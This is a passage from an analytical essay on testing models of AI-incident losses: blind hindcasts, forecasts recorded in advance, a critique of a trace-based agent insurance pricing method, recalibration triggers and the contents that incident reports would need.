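In a blind hindcast, the modeller estimates the loss from a past event without knowing the actual figure. An evaluator from outside the team chooses the events by a fixed rule and tells the modeller only what people knew on the day of each event, such as which service failed, for how long and who used it. The modeller runs a frozen version of the model and submits a probability distribution for each loss, and then the evaluator reveals the actual figures. Participants in the workshop thought that an organisation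 shouldn't audit models for developers it also sells services to, so the evaluator shouldn't sell services to the team.

Famous events make poor tests, because any cyber modeller already knows that NotPetya cost about $10 billion. Obscure outages are better, though fewer of them have reliable loss figures.

The evaluator should set a pass mark before the test. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes two blind tests of forecasts about when AI models would acquire an ability during training. To pass, at least 7 of 10 outcomes had to fall within the forecasts' 90 percent intervals. All 10 did in one test and 9 did in the other. The pass mark was lenient, since intervals that contain only 70 percent of outcomes on average would pass about 65 percent of the time. The perfect score is stronger evidence, because intervals that contain 90 percent of outcomes would achieve it about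 12 times as often as intervals that contain 70 percent.

A test's result also depends on which events the evaluator withholds. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tests predictions of clinical trial results. One set of 90 percent intervals contained about 91 percent of results from trials similar to those used for calibration, and 87 percent from later trials. When the researchers withheld a whole medical field at a time, the figure ranged from 77 to 95 percent.

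A modeller has to estimate AI losses without having seen that kind of event. Withholding every cloud outage, calibrating on power cuts and payment failures, and then estimating the outage losses would be closer to that task than withholding a single outage and calibrating on all the others, which would be a fairly easy test.

The evaluator should report both the width of the intervals and how often they contain the actual loss, because an interval from zero to $1 trillion would contain every outage on record. A blind hindcast can refute a method of estimating losses from cloud outages or power cuts, but a method that passes may still fail on AI incidents because the model discrepancy remains.

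### Forecasts recorded in advance

Forecasting the cost of actual AI incidents removes most of that discrepancy. Soon after an incident, the modeller records a 90 percent interval for its cost, before the total is known. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) outlines a suitable procedure for a different subject, though only as a proposal. Forecasters would timestamp their model, its inputs and their forecasts before the outcomes exist, then score the forecasts by a method chosen in advance. For losses, they would also have to specify which costs count and when the count ends, because the recorded loss from an event can change for years. They should forecast every incident that meets a preset rule, so that nobody can leave out the difficult ones.

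Suppose the modeller forecasts ten incidents, and only 6 of her 90 percent intervals turn out to contain the actual cost. If the intervals were correct and independent, each would have a 10 percent chance of missing. The chances of zero, one, two and three misses would be 34.9, 38.7, 19.4 and 5.7 percent, so:

*P(4 or more misses) = 1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) = 0.013*

If the intervals were sound and the misses independent, four or more misses would happen only about 1.3 percent of the time. This result is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with the intervals, which may be too narrow or centred on the wrong amounts. The evidence is weaker if the misses are not independent, because a single mistake, such as using the wrong hourly wage in every forecast, could cause all four.

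Results like this are plausible. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested language models on numerical forecasting questions and found that their 90 percent intervals contained the right answer 79 percent of the time for the best model and about 62 percent for the worst. The models dated from early 2026 or before, and newer versions generally did better than older ones. But some risk modellers already use language models in place of human experts, and their estimates would inherit this overconfidence unless they corrected for it.

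Ten forecasts are too few to detect milder overconfidence. If the intervals contain 80 percent of losses in the long run, the chance that 6 or fewer out of 10 will contain the actual loss is 12 percent. With fifty forecasts, the modeller could fail the model if 40 or fewer intervals contain the actual loss. Correct intervals would fail that test about 2.5 percent of the time, and intervals that contain 80 percent of losses would fail it about 56 percent of the time.

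Forecasts of modest incidents don't test a model's estimates of extreme losses. Suppose two models both give a median loss of $1 million for a certain kind of incident and a 90 percent interval of $100,000 to $10 million. The first uses a lognormal distribution, which puts the chance of a loss above $1 billion at about 1 in 2.5 million. The second is the same up to $10 million but then follows a Pareto distribution with an α of 1, which puts the chance at 1 in 2,000. Scoring their 90 percent intervals would give both models the same result, however many incidents were included. Still, if a team's intervals are too narrow for million-dollar losses, there is little reason to trust its range for a billion-dollar one.

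### A pricing method validated without claims

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Binyan Xu and three colleagues try to validate a pricing method without any insurance claims data. They call the method trace-economic underwriting, after the trace, or log, of what an agent did during a task.

The method gives each action in the log a score. The score is the action's irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of four other ratings, such as how much the action could affect. Reading a file is completely reversible, so it scores zero. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a chance of failure:

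*R = 0.6 × average score + 0.4 × average score of the worst fifth of actions*

*chance of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R))*

Finally, the method multiplies this chance by the likely cost for that customer and task, and applies the policy's deductible and limit.

In the researchers' worked example, an agent takes ten actions to repair software and update a live database. Eight actions score zero, an edit scores 0.081 and the database update scores 0.621. The researchers calculate a 22 percent chance of failure and, with $29,200 at stake, an expected loss of $6,453.

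Either the rule or the example seems to be wrong. For the worst fifth of actions, the example uses 0.621, which is the score of the single worst action. But there are ten actions, and the worst two average 0.351. With that figure, the chance of failure is about 13 percent and the expected loss about $3,800. The example proposes stopping the agent when the chance of failure exceeds 15 percent, so the choice between the two figures determines whether the agent is stopped.

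The researchers offer several kinds of evidence for the method:

- **A simulated portfolio.** They ran five simulations of 5,000 tasks each. Charging every customer the same price missed the target loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on traces missed it by $569.
- **Real logs.** They applied the method to 1,000 logs from coding agents. Intervening whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of doing so reduced the average of the worst 5 percent of calculated losses by 72 percent.
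- **Outside losses.** They found that all but one of 10,037 public cyber incidents fitted at least one of their categories of loss. To check the scale of their dollar amounts, they collected 31 public cases.
- **Perturbation tests.** They varied severities, review costs and other assumptions within limits 500 times and recalculated the results. They describe this as a sensitivity analysis.
- **An expert audit.** A second expert checked the labels that the team had suggested for 300 logs, and accepted 295 of them unchanged.

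The outside losses are a very loose check on the dollar amounts because they range from $812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $2.3 billion for Change Healthcare, a factor of almost three million. Few assumptions about severity would have looked implausible against that range. The audit is also weaker than it sounds, because the expert saw the suggested labels first. On a separate question about the reasoning behind each loss, the reviewed audit has "yes" for 54 percent of the logs and "partial" for the rest.

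The simulation mostly tests whether the method can recover a number that the researchers built into the data. For each task, the program draws a hidden probability of failure. It generates the action scores by adding small random errors to that probability, and sets the target loss by multiplying the same probability by an average cost. A method that uses the scores should therefore come close to the target. In the simulation, the correlation between the method's ranking of tasks and the true ranking was 0.95. On 5,000 real coding logs, the method ranked a failed task above a successful one only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

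Testing a model on real logs doesn't show whether its dollar estimates are accurate, because the researchers' rules assign the losses. Suppose the rules put the cost of a deleted database at $35,000 when firms lose $350,000. A model that estimated $35,000 would match the label, and an expert who agreed that deleting a database is serious would accept the estimate. The perturbation tests would also miss the error unless their limits allowed a tenfold change.

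The researchers acknowledge most of this, saying that the audit confirms "label validity, but not magnitude" and that their results help to compare policies rather than set final prices. The comparison would still hold if every severity were wrong by the same factor, but might not if they had underestimated financial losses more than coding losses. To test the magnitudes, they could freeze the rules and ask fifty customers to record their staff time, refunds and other costs after each agent mistake.

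### When a test result expires

A model that passed its tests last year may not suit this year's AI systems. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 8 months, compared with about 10 years for a car. If a modeller records ten forecasts over a year and each cost takes another year to settle, the last result arrives two years after the first forecast, when agents will have gone through about three cycles.

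Some inputs will stay accurate for longer than others. The sales a retailer loses when orders stop will probably change slowly, while the share of firms that rely on one provider could change within months. Jackson and colleagues recommend that modellers record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so that they can see which assumptions a new development undermines.

Most participants in their workshop thought that modellers should recalibrate in response to events, not only on fixed dates. Suitable triggers include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, new test results on what AI systems can do, and the failure of a core assumption. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* also proposes that insurers reassess a customer after a major model upgrade, and treat a coding agent that moves into medical or financial work as a different risk. Changes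 in safeguards should also prompt recalibration, since a firm that detects errors in an hour instead of a month will have much smaller losses.

Triggers are more useful when they have numbers attached. In the outage model, the estimated loss is proportional to the number of firms affected. If the modeller assumes that 40 percent of firms depend on one provider, she could commit to recalibrating when the measured share falls below 30 percent or rises above 50 percent, because either change would alter the estimated loss by more than a quarter.

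Frequent recalibration makes testing harder, because a version that lasts four months may never accumulate ten forecasts with known outcomes. The team can instead keep one record across versions, with each forecast made by the version in use at the time. This record tests the team's way of building models, so it is weaker evidence about the current version, but it may be the best available.

### What incident reports would need to contain

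Most of these tests require someone to record actual losses. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious safety incidents to the authorities, and US securities rules require listed companies to disclose major cyber incidents. Trout and colleagues want a similar disclosure rule for severe AI incidents. These duties mainly serve safety regulators and investors, so the reports may not break down losses in a way a modeller could use.

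The shared databases, including the AI Incident Database, have gaps too. The VERIS Community Database, the source of the 10,037 cyber incidents, sorts them by what happened and by whether data leaked, changed or became unavailable. Workshop participants said that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved.

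CSIS proposes a federal AI incident database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. It calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and expects it to supply the missing data on the frequency and severity of losses. Trout and colleagues also favour a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, and a separate one in which insurers would combine public reports with their customers' private data. Jackson and colleagues report support for a trusted body outside both government and industry, and for legal protection for those who disclose risks in good faith.

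An aviation-style reporting system would be useful for near misses, but reports of near collisions don't include repair costs. The Closed Claims Project is a better model for collecting loss amounts. In that project, US malpractice insurers share confidential claims with anaesthetists, who study them to find safer practices. Besides a count of uneventful tasks, a loss modeller would need at least the following for each AI incident.

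| What the report records | What a modeller could estimate |
|---|---|
| Firms affected, and firms using the same model or service | How far a failure spreads |
| When the fault began, when someone noticed it and when work returned to normal | Detection and recovery times |
| Staff hours, refunds, lost sales and legal costs, listed separately | Cost per firm per day |
| Who bore each cost and how much insurers paid | Economic loss and insured loss |
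| Model version, AI's part in the incident and the safeguards in use | Whether the case still applies to current systems |
| Date of each cost figure and whether it is final | How much the total may still change |

Victims who didn't want to reveal their exact costs could report them in bands, such as $100,000 to $300,000. Those bands would be precise enough to test models that may be wrong by a factor of ten.

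### Waiting for claims or publishing now

Some insurers and regulators may prefer to wait for claims data before they publish estimates. Provisional figures can easily be mistaken for evidence. For example, a later paper gave CyberCube's early estimate for the CrowdStrike outage as the actual loss. Detailed models can also look more accurate than they are, and participants in the workshop doubted that current data justify much complexity. An AI company or an insurer could choose whichever published figure suited it. The trace-economic underwriting example also shows that a team can do a lot of validation without learning whether its dollar amounts are right.

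But waiting could take a long time. CSIS says the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature. Insurers usually start with limited cover and expand it as their loss data improve. Trout and colleagues expect this approach to fail for AI because the data will always describe older systems.

People must make some decisions before the data arrive. According to CSIS, the specialist insurers that do cover AI limit their policies to between $25 million and $50 million per customer. An insurer that sets such a limit has some view of how large the losses could be, and outsiders can't check that view unless the insurer publishes it.

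Publishing is therefore the better choice, as long as each estimate comes with a range, a version number, its test results (including failures) and the conditions under which people should stop using it. A modeller who worries that a figure will mislead people or help an attacker can instead give a sealed forecast to a third party, who opens it once the costs are known. This tests her model fairly without releasing an unproven number, but nobody can use a sealed forecast to set a premium.
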